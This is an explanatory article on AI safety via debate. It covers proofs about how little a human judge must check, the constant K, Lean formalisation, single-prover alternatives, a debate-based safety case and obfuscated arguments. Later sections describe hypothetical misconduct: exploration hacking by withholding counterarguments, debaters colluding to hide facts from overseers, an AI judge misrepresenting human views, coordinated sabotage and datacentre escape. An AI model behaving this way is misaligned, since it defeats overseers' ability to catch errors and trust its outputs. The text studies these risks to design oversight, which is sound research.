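| | Halving (Theorem 5.1) | Cross-examination (Theorem 5.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's time | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*T* log *T*) |
| Judge's time | O(*S* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) |
| Questions to the oracle | O(1) | O(1) |
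| Finding the error among 1,024 studies | 10 rounds | Bob names the study at once |
| Studies a person judges | 1 | 1 |

The judge's time no longer depends on the program's memory. The judge has to read the relevant entries and follow the references to them, and each reference takes about log *T* symbols to write. For the contract, an expert would read a disputed clause and the passages it refers to. The number of passages doesn't grow with the length of the contract, provided each step of the checking depends on only a limited amount of text.

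The theorem limits the number of human judgments and the length of each, but a single judgment may still be hard work. Someone has to read study 700 carefully enough to decide whether its method is flawed. Alice and Bob each have to predict the human verdict on all 1,024 studies. The protocol moves almost all the judging from people to models that can imitate their judgment, and a person judges only where the two models disagree.

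Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the two protocols a warm-up and say that the results and their proofs are closely related to classical ones. For example, theorists have long used midpoint snapshots to prove results about PSPACE. The 2023 paper adds a model in which the program queries human judgement, and it counts the resources each participant needs.

### How little the judge can read

The O notation hides constants, which could matter when the judge is a person. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and two universities, studied cross-examination on a simpler kind of task, without the oracle. They worked out exactly how many bits the judge must read from the debate and the input combined.

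The task is now a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of each gate. Bob either accepts her work or names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. If the circuit has *s* gates, the judge reads log *s* bits to learn which gate Bob means, one bit for its claimed output, and two for its inputs. The total is log *s* + 3 bits, which is 13 for 1,024 gates and 23 for about a million.

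The judge cannot read many fewer bits than cross-examination requires. If the judge reads *k* bits and uses each one to decide where to look next, at most 2*ᵏ* places could affect the verdict. When the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, those places must include all *n* bits, so *k* must be at least log *n*. For a circuit only a few times larger than its input, cross-examination is therefore within a few bits of the minimum.

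The same method works on the judge's own calculations. If a debate ends with the judge doing a long computation on everything the debaters wrote, Alice can write out that computation too and Bob can point to a mistake in it, so the judge again checks only one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this to prove that whenever a debate of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge can settle a problem, some debate can settle it while the judge reads only O(log *n*) bits. This general result allows the debaters unlimited computing power, so it does not show that an honest debater with limited computing power could take part. In the circuit protocol, both debaters only have to evaluate the circuit.

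Proving that easy problems require the judge to read noticeably more would also be very hard. A proof that the judge must read at least log *n* + 6 bits for some problem in P would imply that every circuit for that problem has at least 8*n* gates. The best lower bound proved for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5*n*, and improving such bounds is a central open problem in complexity theory.

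## Theory: when human judgement varies and the AI writes its own plan

The halving and cross-examination protocols work only if people never vary in their answers. But if a hundred readers judge whether a study's method has a clear flaw, some will say yes and others no. In the conference version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a human judgement as a random draw, in which the judge asks a person picked at random. The answer to each question is then no longer fixed but has some probability of being yes, and asking again gives a new, independent answer. They note that RLHF already treats raters' comparisons this way.

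The program's final answer now also varies from run to run, so correctness is defined by how often it answers yes. It must do so in more than two thirds of its runs when the right answer is yes, and in fewer than one third when the right answer is no.

### Why Bob can no longer name a false entry

In the earlier review of 1,024 studies, the program answers yes if at least 613 of them qualify. If 55% of readers would say "include" for each study, an average run ends with a tally of about 563, and only about one run in a thousand reaches 613, so the right answer is clearly no. But Alice can still write a transcript with 613 inclusions. Most readers would agree with each "include", and every tally follows from the one before. Bob can't point to a false entry, because only the combination is very unlikely.

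Random answers also hurt Alice when she is honest. If she reports a genuine run and Bob challenges one of her inclusions, the judge asks another reader, who disagrees with her 45% of the time.

The remedy is for Alice to state a probability at each step and for the entry to be drawn at random using that probability. The judge can test the probability by asking many people the same question. But a finite number of answers gives only an estimate, so the judge has to tolerate small errors, and a dishonest Alice can make one at every step.

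In some programs these errors add up quickly. Suppose a contract has 1,024 clauses and is valid only if every clause is sound, and readers reject each clause one time in 500. The contract then passes in about 13% of runs, so the right answer is no. If Alice claims that readers always accept every clause, the contract passes every time. Her claim is off by only 0.2 percentage points per clause, or about 2/*T*. To catch her, the judge would have to show a single clause to about 500 readers to expect even one rejection.

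### The constant K

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a Lipschitz constant, a standard mathematical term for a limit on how fast an output can change with its input. Let *O* be the actual population of raters and *O*′ any other population, which may answer some questions differently. A program *M* is *K*-Lipschitz at *O* if, for every *O*′,

sup over *x* of |P[*M*ᴼ(*x*) = 1] − P[*M*ᴼ′(*x*) = 1]| < *K* · sup over *z* of |P[*O*(*z*) = 1] − P[*O*′(*z*) = 1]|

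Here 1 means yes, *x* ranges over the program's inputs, *z* ranges over the questions people can be asked, and "sup" is in effect the largest value. The right side contains the biggest disagreement between the two populations on any single question. The left side is the biggest resulting change in the program's chance of answering yes. If *K* is 3, for example, shifting every human judgement by one percentage point changes that chance by less than three points.

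*K* is at most about *T*. A shift of one percentage point in each judgement can change the course of at most one run in a hundred at each step, so the total change over *T* steps is at most *T* percentage points.

The conference version illustrates the two extremes with two questions about a survey of *n* people: what share of them say yes, and whether the number of yeses is odd. Small errors in individual answers hardly affect the first result, but a single wrong answer reverses the second. If each of 1,024 answers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being recorded wrongly, the second result will be right only about 56% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it almost meaningless to ask human raters a question like the second, because any real estimate of human judgement contains small errors.

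### The protocol

The protocol for Theorem 6.2, the main result of the paper, follows the program one step at a time. At each step:

1. Alice states the probability that the next entry is yes, given the earlier entries on which it depends.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point.
3. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the entry is yes. Otherwise it is no.
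4. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it.

If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry is the verdict. If he stops it, the judge collects *r* human answers to the disputed question and compares the share of yes answers with Alice's probability. Bob wins if the two differ by at least 1/(4*d*); otherwise Alice wins. The paper sets *d* to 150*K*, rounded up, and *r* to 192*d*² log 100. Some steps are plain arithmetic, so the judge can recompute them without human judgement.

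The joint draw prevents Alice from choosing convenient outcomes. If she supplies 0.7 and Bob supplies 0.6, they add the numbers to get 1.3 and keep the fractional part, 0.3. As long as one of them picks a number uniformly at random, the result is uniformly random, whatever the other picks. This works only if neither knows the other's number in advance, so each debater gets the opponent's number by cross-examining a separate copy of the opponent.

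By Theorem 6.2, the honest debater needs O(*K*²*T* log *T*) time. The judge needs O(*K*² + *l* log *T*) time, where *l* is again the length of one question, and asks people O(*K*²) questions. The judge decides yes with probability at least 3/5 when the right answer is yes and Alice is honest, and with probability at most 2/5 when the right answer is no and Bob is honest.

An honest debater may therefore lose two debates in five. At that rate, the judge must take the majority verdict of well over a hundred debates to bring the chance of error below 1%.

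### Why the honest side has the advantage

The proof must handle three sets of estimates of how people would answer, one from each debater and one from the judge, who samples real answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose the tolerances so that ordinary sampling errors rarely decide a debate.

| | Size of gap | With *K* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest Alice's error almost always stays below | 1/(8*d*) | 0.08 percentage points |
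| The judge sides with Bob if the sample differs from Alice's probability by | 1/(4*d*) | 0.17 percentage points |
| Honest Bob stops the debate if his own estimate differs from Alice's by | 1/(2*d*) | 0.33 percentage points |

Suppose Alice is honest and Bob stops the debate for no good reason. Alice's probability is within 1/(8*d*) of the truth, so Bob wins only if the judge's sample is off by at least another 1/(8*d*). With *r* answers, this happens less than one time in 50.

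If Alice is dishonest and one of her probabilities is off by at least 3/(4*d*), Bob is almost certain to notice and stop the debate, and the judge then sides with him at least 98% of the time. For errors between 3/(8*d*) and 3/(4*d*), Bob may or may not stop the debate, but if he does, he still wins at least 98% of the time. Smaller errors usually go unchallenged, and the proof has to show that they can't add up to a wrong verdict.

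It does this by induction, working backwards from the last step. Suppose Alice says 75% where 74.9% of people would say yes, and Bob lets it pass. The debate then continues as it would with a slightly different population, in which 75% say yes to that question. Each earlier step adds another question that this imagined population answers at Alice's rate. Once the argument reaches the first step, the whole debate is equivalent to running the original program with this population, whose answers differ from the real ones by less than 1/*d* on every question. By the definition of *K*, this changes the final probability by less than *K*/*d*, which is at most 1/150.

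When the right answer is yes, the program answers yes at least 2/3 of the time. Subtracting 1/150 for unchallenged errors and multiplying by 49/50 twice for unlucky samples leaves about 0.634, which is more than 3/5. When the right answer is no, the program answers yes at most 1/3 of the time. Adding 1/150 for unchallenged errors, 1/25 for the chance that Alice gets away with a larger error, and 1/50 for the chance that Bob stops at a harmless step gives exactly 2/5.

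### Caffeine and exam results

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher gives the debaters a plan in ordinary language, which tells them to search for studies, discard any with clear flaws in their methods, and keep only randomised controlled trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks of intervention. The debaters should then combine the results statistically and look for reasons why the studies differ. This plan is the program *M*, and the oracle answers questions such as whether a study has a clear flaw.

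Alice carries out the plan and lists the evidence for each decision, such as the passages that justify leaving a study out. For one study, she estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would see a clear flaw, and she leaves the study out. Bob stops the debate there, and the judge sends the question to human raters. If the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4, Alice wins.

If 90% of the raters saw a clear flaw, Alice would lose because she had said 75%, even though most of them would agree with leaving the study out. Even with *K* = 1, she wins only if the raters' share falls between about 74.8% and 75.2%. The rule has to be this strict because the judge checks only one step, and if Alice could be 15 points off there, she could be 15 points off at every step.

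### What "constant" means

When *K* is a fixed number, O(*K*²) means that the number of human answers doesn't grow with the length of the task. It does not mean that the number is small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not work out an example, but their formula gives one directly. With *K* = 1, *d* is 150, and the judge collects

*r* = 192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 19.9 million

answers to the single disputed question. (The logarithm has to be the natural one, because otherwise the proof would not give its stated error of one in 50.) The conference version of 2024 uses the same constants, so it gives the same figure.

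These constants come from a proof, and nobody tried to make them small. The proof bounds the sampling error with a fairly loose inequality. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard alternative, gives the same guarantee with a sixth as many answers, about 3.3 million. Other choices in the proof could probably be tightened too. But the growth with *K*² is harder to avoid with this kind of sampling, because estimating a percentage ten times more precisely generally takes a hundred times as many answers.

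Instead of using debate, people could make every judgement in the program themselves. This takes at most *T* answers and, by the definition of a correct program, gives the right result at least two times in three. With the paper's constants, debate therefore needs fewer human answers only when *T* is more than about 20 million times *K*². More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under the theorem, debate saves human effort only when *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*.

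Short statements of the result sometimes omit this condition. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues present an informal theorem that any problem a probabilistic algorithm can solve needs only O(1) questions to people, without mentioning *K*. Their 2026 result on how little the judge has to read doesn't resolve this either, because they list how many more resources are needed when human judgement is added as an open problem.

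The honest debaters also have to estimate probabilities, which they do in the proof by sampling their own predictions of how people would answer. For the 1,024-study review, this would take almost 50 million predictions per step, even with *K* = 1. Real models could presumably avoid most of this work by estimating the probabilities directly.

### When K is small

*K* depends on how the program combines people's answers and how close the result is. In the review where 55% of readers would include each study, Alice has to raise every probability by about five percentage points to get an even chance of reaching 613, which makes *K* about 13. If the expected tally is close to 613, a much smaller shift can change the result, and *K* rises to about 25. In such close cases, *K* grows with the square root of the number of studies, and at that rate the theorem no longer saves anything.

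A clear majority gives a smaller constant. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), from DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and two universities, uses a related condition called *ρ*-stability. It limits how much the answer to a question can change when the answers to its parts change slightly, even if those changes are coordinated. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority disappears if a sixth of all the studies change sides. If those are chosen at random from the positive studies, each positive study has a one in four chance of changing, but the majority is certain to be lost. The effect on the whole is four times the effect on any one part, so *ρ* is 4 however many studies there are.

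Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious of conclusions that depend very precisely on many imprecise judgments. This seems right for a literature review, where a result is weak evidence if a few doubtful studies could reverse it. The argument is less convincing for contracts. In Lockheed Martin's case, the contract itself made the answer sensitive to such judgments, so the sensitivity couldn't be dismissed as the result of a badly chosen question.

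The 2023 paper uses the contract as its motivating example but doesn't calculate *K* for it, so the calculation below is not from the paper. Suppose a contract passes only if all *T* clauses pass, and a reader accepts each sound clause with probability *p*. A sound contract then passes with probability *p*ᵀ. For that probability to be at least 2/3 with 1,024 clauses, readers must accept each sound clause at least 99.96% of the time. If every *p* falls by a tiny amount *δ*, the chance that the contract passes falls by about *T* × *p*ᵀ⁻¹ × *δ*, which is at least 2/3 × *T* × *δ*. So *K* is of order *T*, and the number of human answers the judge needs grows with *T*², which would take more human work than having someone read every clause.

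If readers always agreed, the earlier protocol without randomness would settle the matter with one question. But a clause that everyone accepts looks almost the same as one that 1 reader in 500 rejects, and the difference matters across a long contract.

Changing the program can fix this. Suppose it collects 101 ratings of each clause and follows the majority, and that on every clause at least 80% of raters are right. In any other population whose answers differ by less than 10 percentage points, at least 70% of raters are still right on each clause, so a majority of 101 is almost never wrong. Over all 1,024 clauses combined, such a shift of *δ* in the raters' answers changes the final probability by less than 1.4*δ*. A shift of 10 points or more could change the final probability by as much as 1, but that is still at most ten times the shift. *K* is therefore at most 10, compared with at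 least 680 before.

To keep *K* at this level for longer contracts, the number of ratings per clause only has to grow with the logarithm of *T*. The repaired program is not much longer than the original, and the judge's work no longer grows with the length of the contract. But with the paper's constants, *K* = 10 still requires almost 2 billion human answers at a disputed step, while collecting all 101 ratings for every clause would take about 103,000. The repair makes the theorem useful in principle for very long documents, but not for a contract of this size.

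The repair also depends on raters leaning clearly towards the right answer. If they split evenly on a clause, more ratings make the majority more sensitive to small shifts, and if most raters make the same mistake, they make the wrong verdict more certain.

### A proof checked by computer

DeepMind also released a version of Theorem 6.2 written in Lean 4, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical proof. The project was partly an exercise. Irving (2023) announced it on a forum for Lean users in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calling the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". He said the project would help if the researchers later wanted to formalise follow-up results.

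According to the project's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the code proves that the protocol is correct, meaning that the honest side wins with the required probability. For running time, it counts only questions to the oracle, so it does not check the paper's full time bounds. It also leaves out the amount of memory needed.

The Lean version differs from the printed protocol in other ways. It uses a trusted source of randomness, so it does not check the step in which Alice and Bob combine their random numbers. It also has different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust those in the code if they are unsure. It defines *K* for each input separately, whereas the paper takes the worst case over all inputs. This makes the Lean theorem slightly stronger, because a review with a clear result can have a small *K* even if the same program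 would have a large one on more evenly balanced studies.

A computer can check that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that people's answers behave like independent random draws or that a given task has a small *K*. Checking the definitions carefully can still matter. An earlier preprint of the prover-estimator paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the error, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues now define stability by the probability that each part's answer changes, taken separately.

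### When Alice writes the plan

So far the researcher has supplied the program. In practice, people may want an AI system to plan a task as well as carry it out. In the caffeine example, the researcher could ask whether caffeine improves learning and have Alice write a plan, justify each step and carry it out.

Theorems 7.1 and 7.2 cover this case using what complexity theorists call a witness, which is a proposed solution together with whatever is needed to check it. A completed sudoku is a witness that the puzzle has a solution. For the caffeine question, the witness is Alice's plan and her argument that it is good. The program *M* now checks that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, then carries out the plan.

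Alice first writes down her witness. She and Bob then use one of the earlier protocols to debate whether *M* accepts it. If a good plan exists and Alice has it, she can defend it as before. If the right answer is no, *M* rejects every plan she could write, so Bob only has to find a bad step in the one she wrote.

Theorem 7.1 applies when human answers never vary, and it has the same guarantees as Theorem 5.3. The paper gives the honest debater's time as O(*T*), but the proof relies on Theorem 5.3, where that time is O(*T* log *T*). Theorem 7.2 allows answers to vary and has the same bounds as Theorem 6.2, including the factor of *K*² and the probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5. In both theorems, *T* is the time needed to check the witness.

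Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the witness to the honest debaters as an input and require them to work efficiently from there, so the time needed to find the witness does not count. For some problems, finding a solution may take far longer than checking one. If Alice can't find a good plan, she will lose even when one exists, so a defeat shows that her plan was bad, but not that the task is impossible.

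The theorems also require a justification from Alice that people could verify in full if they had enough time. The debate only spares them from doing so. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say problems of this kind are arguably the most important for safety, because they include the case where an AI system proposes a plan and argues at length that it will have the desired outcome.

The instruction to check that every step is clearly correct raises the same difficulty as the contract. If one bad step is enough to reject the plan, *K* can grow with the number of steps, and Theorem 7.2 then saves no human effort. The program would have to take majorities of several ratings, or the plan would need enough independent support that a few doubtful steps could not invalidate it.

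## What the proofs assume about debaters, judges and training

Brown-Cohen and colleagues would turn the game in their theorems into a training method by having two pretrained language models play Alice and Bob in self-play, rewarding each for winning. The debaters predict human answers, and only the judge's questions go to real raters. Once people are using the model, the debates continue without raters, and the user trusts Alice's answer as long as Bob doesn't object.

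The theorems don't cover that last arrangement. In training, a rater rules on Bob's objection, and Bob loses if it is baseless. In use, nobody rules on it. The developer has to rely on Bob having learned when to object, because the system would be useless if he always objected and would let every mistake through if he never did.

It is also unclear how the arrangement would work for an AI agent that acts step by step and never writes out a complete plan. In a 2025 online discussion of DeepMind's safety plans, a critic asked whether developers would have to keep stopping such an agent to hold debates. The reply was that they could hold the debate afterwards, and that once the model was in use, debates would serve as an audit. An audit may lead a company to withdraw a bad model, but it can't prevent the action it examines.

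### Reasoning that people could check

The theorems apply only to tasks whose reasoning a person could verify in full, given enough time, which Brown-Cohen and his co-authors call a key requirement and a limitation. The review of 1,024 studies meets this requirement because Alice can write down a judgement and a tally for each study. But a capable model may reach correct answers without reasoning that a person could check. A Go program can rate a position as won because of patterns it picked up over millions of games, without any line-by-line argument. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors accept that very powerful systems may perform feasible computations that have no transcript of manageable length that a person could check.

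Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, including Irving, raise the same problem for AI research in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). (A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing a system is safe enough for a particular use.) Researchers learn from experience which experiments are worth running, and an AI system might need an enormous tree of claims to justify a similar instinct. If it can't produce one, debate will presumably favour a worse plan that is easier to defend.

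They also worry about false claims that are easy to defend. A debater could use a term in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part would not notice. Cross-examination can expose this trick, but prover-estimator debate, the newer protocol on which they base their sketch, doesn't penalize it.

The 2018 game covered more problems, because debaters with unlimited computing power could argue about a transcript too long for anyone to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not simply return to that assumption, because it allows obfuscated arguments, whose errors an honest debater with limited computing power cannot find. They leave open whether some intermediate model would let such a debater win without a transcript that humans can check.

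### Predicting what people would say

The theorems assume that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately on any question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that this "may attribute too much power to these systems" and ask whether an approximately correct prediction would be enough.

Under the current protocols, predicting people's answers very accurately often would not be enough for Alice to win. Suppose people's answers never vary, and Alice predicts them correctly for 99.9% of studies. If her mistakes are independent, she has only a 36% chance of getting all 1,024 studies right. A single mistake lets Bob win, even if it doesn't change the result. For example, if the true tally is 700 and Alice wrongly includes one more study, she is still right that the tally has reached 613, but Bob can name that study and the judge will reject her entry.

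The protocol for varying answers tolerates errors of at most 0.17 percentage points, even with *K* = 1. This limit applies to Alice's worst prediction rather than her average one, because Bob chooses where to stop the debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the debaters to learn more about human judgement as training goes on. But each debate collects human answers to at most one question, and only if the debaters disagree about it. Two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. If both wrongly predict that people would include a study, Bob doesn't object, so nobody asks a person.

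In their 2026 work on how little a judge needs to read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters know even more about the judge. They proved that O(log *n*) bits are enough for any problem that a debate of polynomial length can settle. They also proved the converse, provided the judge may use a table of polynomial size prepared in advance for each length of input. A judge who reads so few bits can only ever look in a limited number of places, so the debaters can leave out any round the judge would never look at, and the table can list everything the judge might do. Choosing places at random hardly helps, because when the answer depends on every bit of the input, a judge who errs at most a third of the time still has to read about log *n* − 3 bits.

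The researchers say that an input of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. But that is the minimum, and their method takes log *m* + 3 queries, where *m* is the number of gates in the judge's circuit. If *m* is a million cubed, the judge reads about 63 bits, which is still very few.

The result applies to a judge whose procedure is known exactly. Alice has to write out every step of the judge's calculation, which she can't do if the judge is a person or a large language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens with such opaque judges or with debaters whose computing power is limited, and whether a judge would need to read so little of a debate between real language models.

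### When most people make the same mistake

The theorems define the right answer as the one the program gives when people answer its questions. Suppose a study has a serious statistical flaw that 80% of readers miss, and Alice predicts that 20% will notice it. Bob may know the flaw is real, but if he stops the debate, the judge's sample of raters will agree with Alice and he will lose. Bob stays silent because the protocol's "honest" strategy is to predict the raters correctly.

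In a less formal debate, Bob could explain the flaw before the raters answered. That would help if the explanation changed their minds. Shah meant this case when he described what debate could correct.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that human judgement "is fallible in many ways" and that the source of the judge's answers is likely to be flawed in practice. Flaws are especially likely if developers replace the raters with a reward model trained on a limited number of human answers. The theorem for varying answers deals with part of the problem by allowing people to disagree at random. It is still unknown whether debate can work if the answers are wrong on a small set of questions, or on a set chosen at random.

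Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they concentrate on systematic ones, such as those caused by claims that play on people's biases or emotions. They suggest holding trial debates in subjects like mathematics, where researchers can compare the raters' verdicts with known answers. But raters who are accurate in mathematics may be less accurate in other subjects, and nobody knows how low the rate of systematic error has to be. They also suggest letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest things to secure, even though their example leaves out questions of value.

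The critic in the 2025 discussion doubted that people could tell which side was right, because they fail to do so even in public debates where the answer is obvious. The 2023 protocols require less of people. A rater answers one narrow question and never has to decide which debater made the better case overall, but the whole verdict then depends on that answer.

### Whether training finds the honest strategy

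The same critic thought that this kind of oversight assumed alignment in many places, for instance by supposing that developers could give a debater or a judge the goal of getting to the truth. The reply was that developers don't need to give debaters that goal, because they design a game that honesty wins. The theorems come close to showing this, but they often establish only that "honesty is always a winning move", not that it is "the only winning move". They assume that the models are capable enough, not that developers can choose the models' goals. The reply also conceded that reinforcement learning may not produce the theoretically best behaviour in practice.

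Both sides agreed that the judge needs to care about the truth. The critic was willing to assume this of a human judge but called it "a wild assumption" for an AI. One proposal is to have each generation of AI, once aligned, judge the next. The critic replied that no current model is fully aligned and that each generation would be at most as well aligned as the one before. The other side thought alignment could either improve or worsen between generations, because a stronger model is also better at finding the situations in which it would misbehave, and developers can train its successor on those.

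The reply is right about the 2023 theorems, which never assume that a debater wants to be honest. But a winning move may not be the only winning move, as the protocol for varying answers shows. When the right answer is yes, an honest Alice wins at least three times in five, but she may do slightly better by shifting each of her probabilities in her own favour, by too little for an honest Bob to object. The condition on *K* that protects the verdict from small errors also limits her gain from them to less than one percentage point. Training would still reward this dishonesty, although it is harmless.

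Training might also fail to reach the honest strategy. Buhl and colleagues say that reaching it depends on three claims: efficient models that play the game nearly as well as possible exist, training has converged, and it has converged on that near-best play rather than on a worse strategy that neither debater can improve by a small change. They would support the first claim with a proof and the second by checking that further training brings little improvement. They have only weak evidence for the third, because computers can efficiently find the best play in certain games small enough to write out as a table, but a debate between language models is not one of these games.

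They worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument because it doesn't want people to know about it. Their safety case therefore needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models are not passing up much reward. Nobody knows how to get a robust one. One idea is to train another model to predict how much further exploration would increase reward. Another is to freeze Alice and train Bob harder against her. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back.

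Buhl and colleagues like this way of stating the problem because it requires only a measure of missed reward, not a definition of scheming. They note that it depends on a good reward. If the judge rewards the wrong answers, more exploration may make things worse.

### Unequal or colluding debaters

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two AI models with equal abilities, one of which tells the truth, and that this may be unrealistic. The 2023 theorems don't require equal computing power, because the honest debater has a limited amount and still beats an opponent with an unlimited amount. But equal ability to predict people does matter, because if Alice falls short of the accuracy that the protocol demands, an opponent who predicts people better will find her mistakes.

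The objection about truthfulness is more serious. When the right answer is no, the guarantee holds only if Bob plays the honest strategy. If he lets a false claim pass, the judge never asks about it. The reward is zero-sum, so Bob has a reason to object, and he and Alice can't both earn more by cooperating. But this prevents collusion only while reward guides them. Two copies of one model might share some other aim, such as hiding a fact from their overseers, and once training ends they get no reward for exposing each other.

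A debater could also collude with an AI judge. The safety case uses a model that imitates human judges, and Buhl and colleagues worry that this model might deliberately misrepresent what people would say. They would test whether the model could do this, but are unsure whether tests could rule it out for a sufficiently capable judge. The 2023 proposal avoids this risk during training by sending the judge's questions to real people.

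### One prover instead of two

Chen, Kalai and Xi, all at MIT, avoid both problems by removing Bob. This fails for some tasks, including the earlier question of whether an odd number of studies qualify. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for all computations that consult an oracle, and therefore look for tasks in which a few false answers do no harm.

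They call a computation *ε*-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a share *ε* of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the true tally in the literature review is 560. Alice has to falsify 53 answers to reach 613, which is just over 5% of them, so for this set of studies the review tolerates errors in 5% of the answers. One of their protocols would check her claim as follows:

1. Alice runs the program, records every question and answer, and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record. She can't change the record later without the change showing.
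2. She gives a cryptographic proof that she knows a record matching the fingerprint and that the program answers yes when it uses the answers in it.
3. The judge picks 2/*ε* entries at random, which is 40 here. Alice reveals them, and people check the answers.

If Alice has falsified 53 answers, there is about a 12% chance that none of them is among the 40 people check, and repeating the check reduces that chance. If she has falsified fewer than 53, she can't reach 613. People check 40 studies however long the list is, as long as the share of false answers needed to change the result stays the same.

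Chen and colleagues prove results for robust computations and for low-degree oracles, which have a particular mathematical structure. In the table below, *d* is the number of layers of questions, where each layer may depend on answers from earlier layers. The figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Condition | Computing power of a cheating AI | Questions the judge asks |
|---|---|---|
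| *ε*-robust computation | Unlimited | *d*/*ε* |
| *ε*-robust computation, with cryptography | Polynomial | 1/*ε* |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | Polynomial | 1 |

The cryptographic protocols require less work, but they are secure only if the AI system can't break the cryptography. The protocol for low-degree oracles needs just one question because a false record would differ from the oracle at almost every point. However, the judge must be able to ask about a random point in an abstract number system. A database can be converted into this form, but no one could ask a human rater such a question.

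Robustness is the more promising condition for human judgement. Chen and colleagues argue that a result is not very meaningful if a few human mistakes could change it, and that taking the majority answer from several people could make many tasks robust. But the formal condition must hold for every input, and the review fails it when the true tally is 612, because changing one answer then reverses the result.

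Contracts are harder still, although Chen and colleagues use them as an example. If one of 1,024 clauses is bad, a random check of 40 clauses will miss it 96% of the time. Collecting many ratings of each clause doesn't help much, because Alice only has to falsify the ratings of the bad one. In a debate, Bob can point to that clause immediately. The single-prover method suits tasks in which many judgments each count for a little, while debate keeps its advantage when one error decides the outcome. Chen and colleagues have not tested their protocols with real AI systems, and they leave open which oversight tasks are robust enough.

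### What a safety case would need

Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, in a datacentre with no outside connection. It might work for 12 hours, which they take to replace one or two weeks of human labour, and then send out a paper. Developers reset the datacentre after each run. A separate copy of the system advises staff but can't run code. The developer would have to defend four claims:

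1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The 2023 theorems mainly concern the second claim. For the third, the developers would keep holding debates about the agent's actions and retraining it on the results. This continues to reward Bob for objecting, unlike the arrangement in the 2023 paper. The developers check the finished paper more strictly, by holding several debates about it and using it only if it passes every time.

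The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions it would take to do serious damage. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and makes one mistake on average. Sabotage that required ten mistakes would be very unlikely if the mistakes were independent. But Buhl and colleagues assume that every mistake is as harmful as possible, and their argument works only if separate runs can't coordinate. Copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating. The average error rate could then be low even if one run contained many deliberate mistakes.

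The argument would fail if one bad action could cause a disaster, because retraining afterwards would be too late. Even for the research agent, Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". It lacks exploration guarantees and needs a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases because AI researchers have tended to use a safety case to justify a finished system, whereas engineers in older safety-critical industries use one to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which plans training, use and retraining together. But the sketch identifies three dangers and works through only one, that the agent might produce false research. It leaves malicious code and escape from the datacentre to other arguments.

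## Obfuscated arguments: errors that no one can locate

Buhl and colleagues' safety case still needs a protocol that overcomes a weakness reported in 2020. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described debates between people that continued the OpenAI work behind cross-examination. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for the debater who made it. They had no remedy for these obfuscated arguments and thought such arguments might limit both debate and iterated amplification.

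### Debates about physics

The debaters argued about physics problems, including ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Mark Xu, Chris Painter, Mihnea Maftei and Ronny Fernandez took part in many of the debates, and paid contractors joined the experiments. The researchers needed judges who could follow an argument but not solve the problem themselves. The first judges, recruited online, often seemed inattentive or poor at critical reasoning, so the researchers introduced a test. To pass, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

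Dishonest debaters had several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them:

| What a dishonest debater could do | New rule |
|---|---|
| Dodge questions and steer away from weak points | Both sides state explicit claims and objections, and the next round takes up one of them |
| Make true claims that together give a false impression | The next round may be about whether the claims support the answer |
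| Use a vague term and choose its meaning later | The opponent may question a copy of the debater that hasn't seen the later rounds |
| Ask the same question again and again | Choosing the topic of the next round costs a few points |
| Claim to be 99.99% sure when 98% is right | Points depend on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

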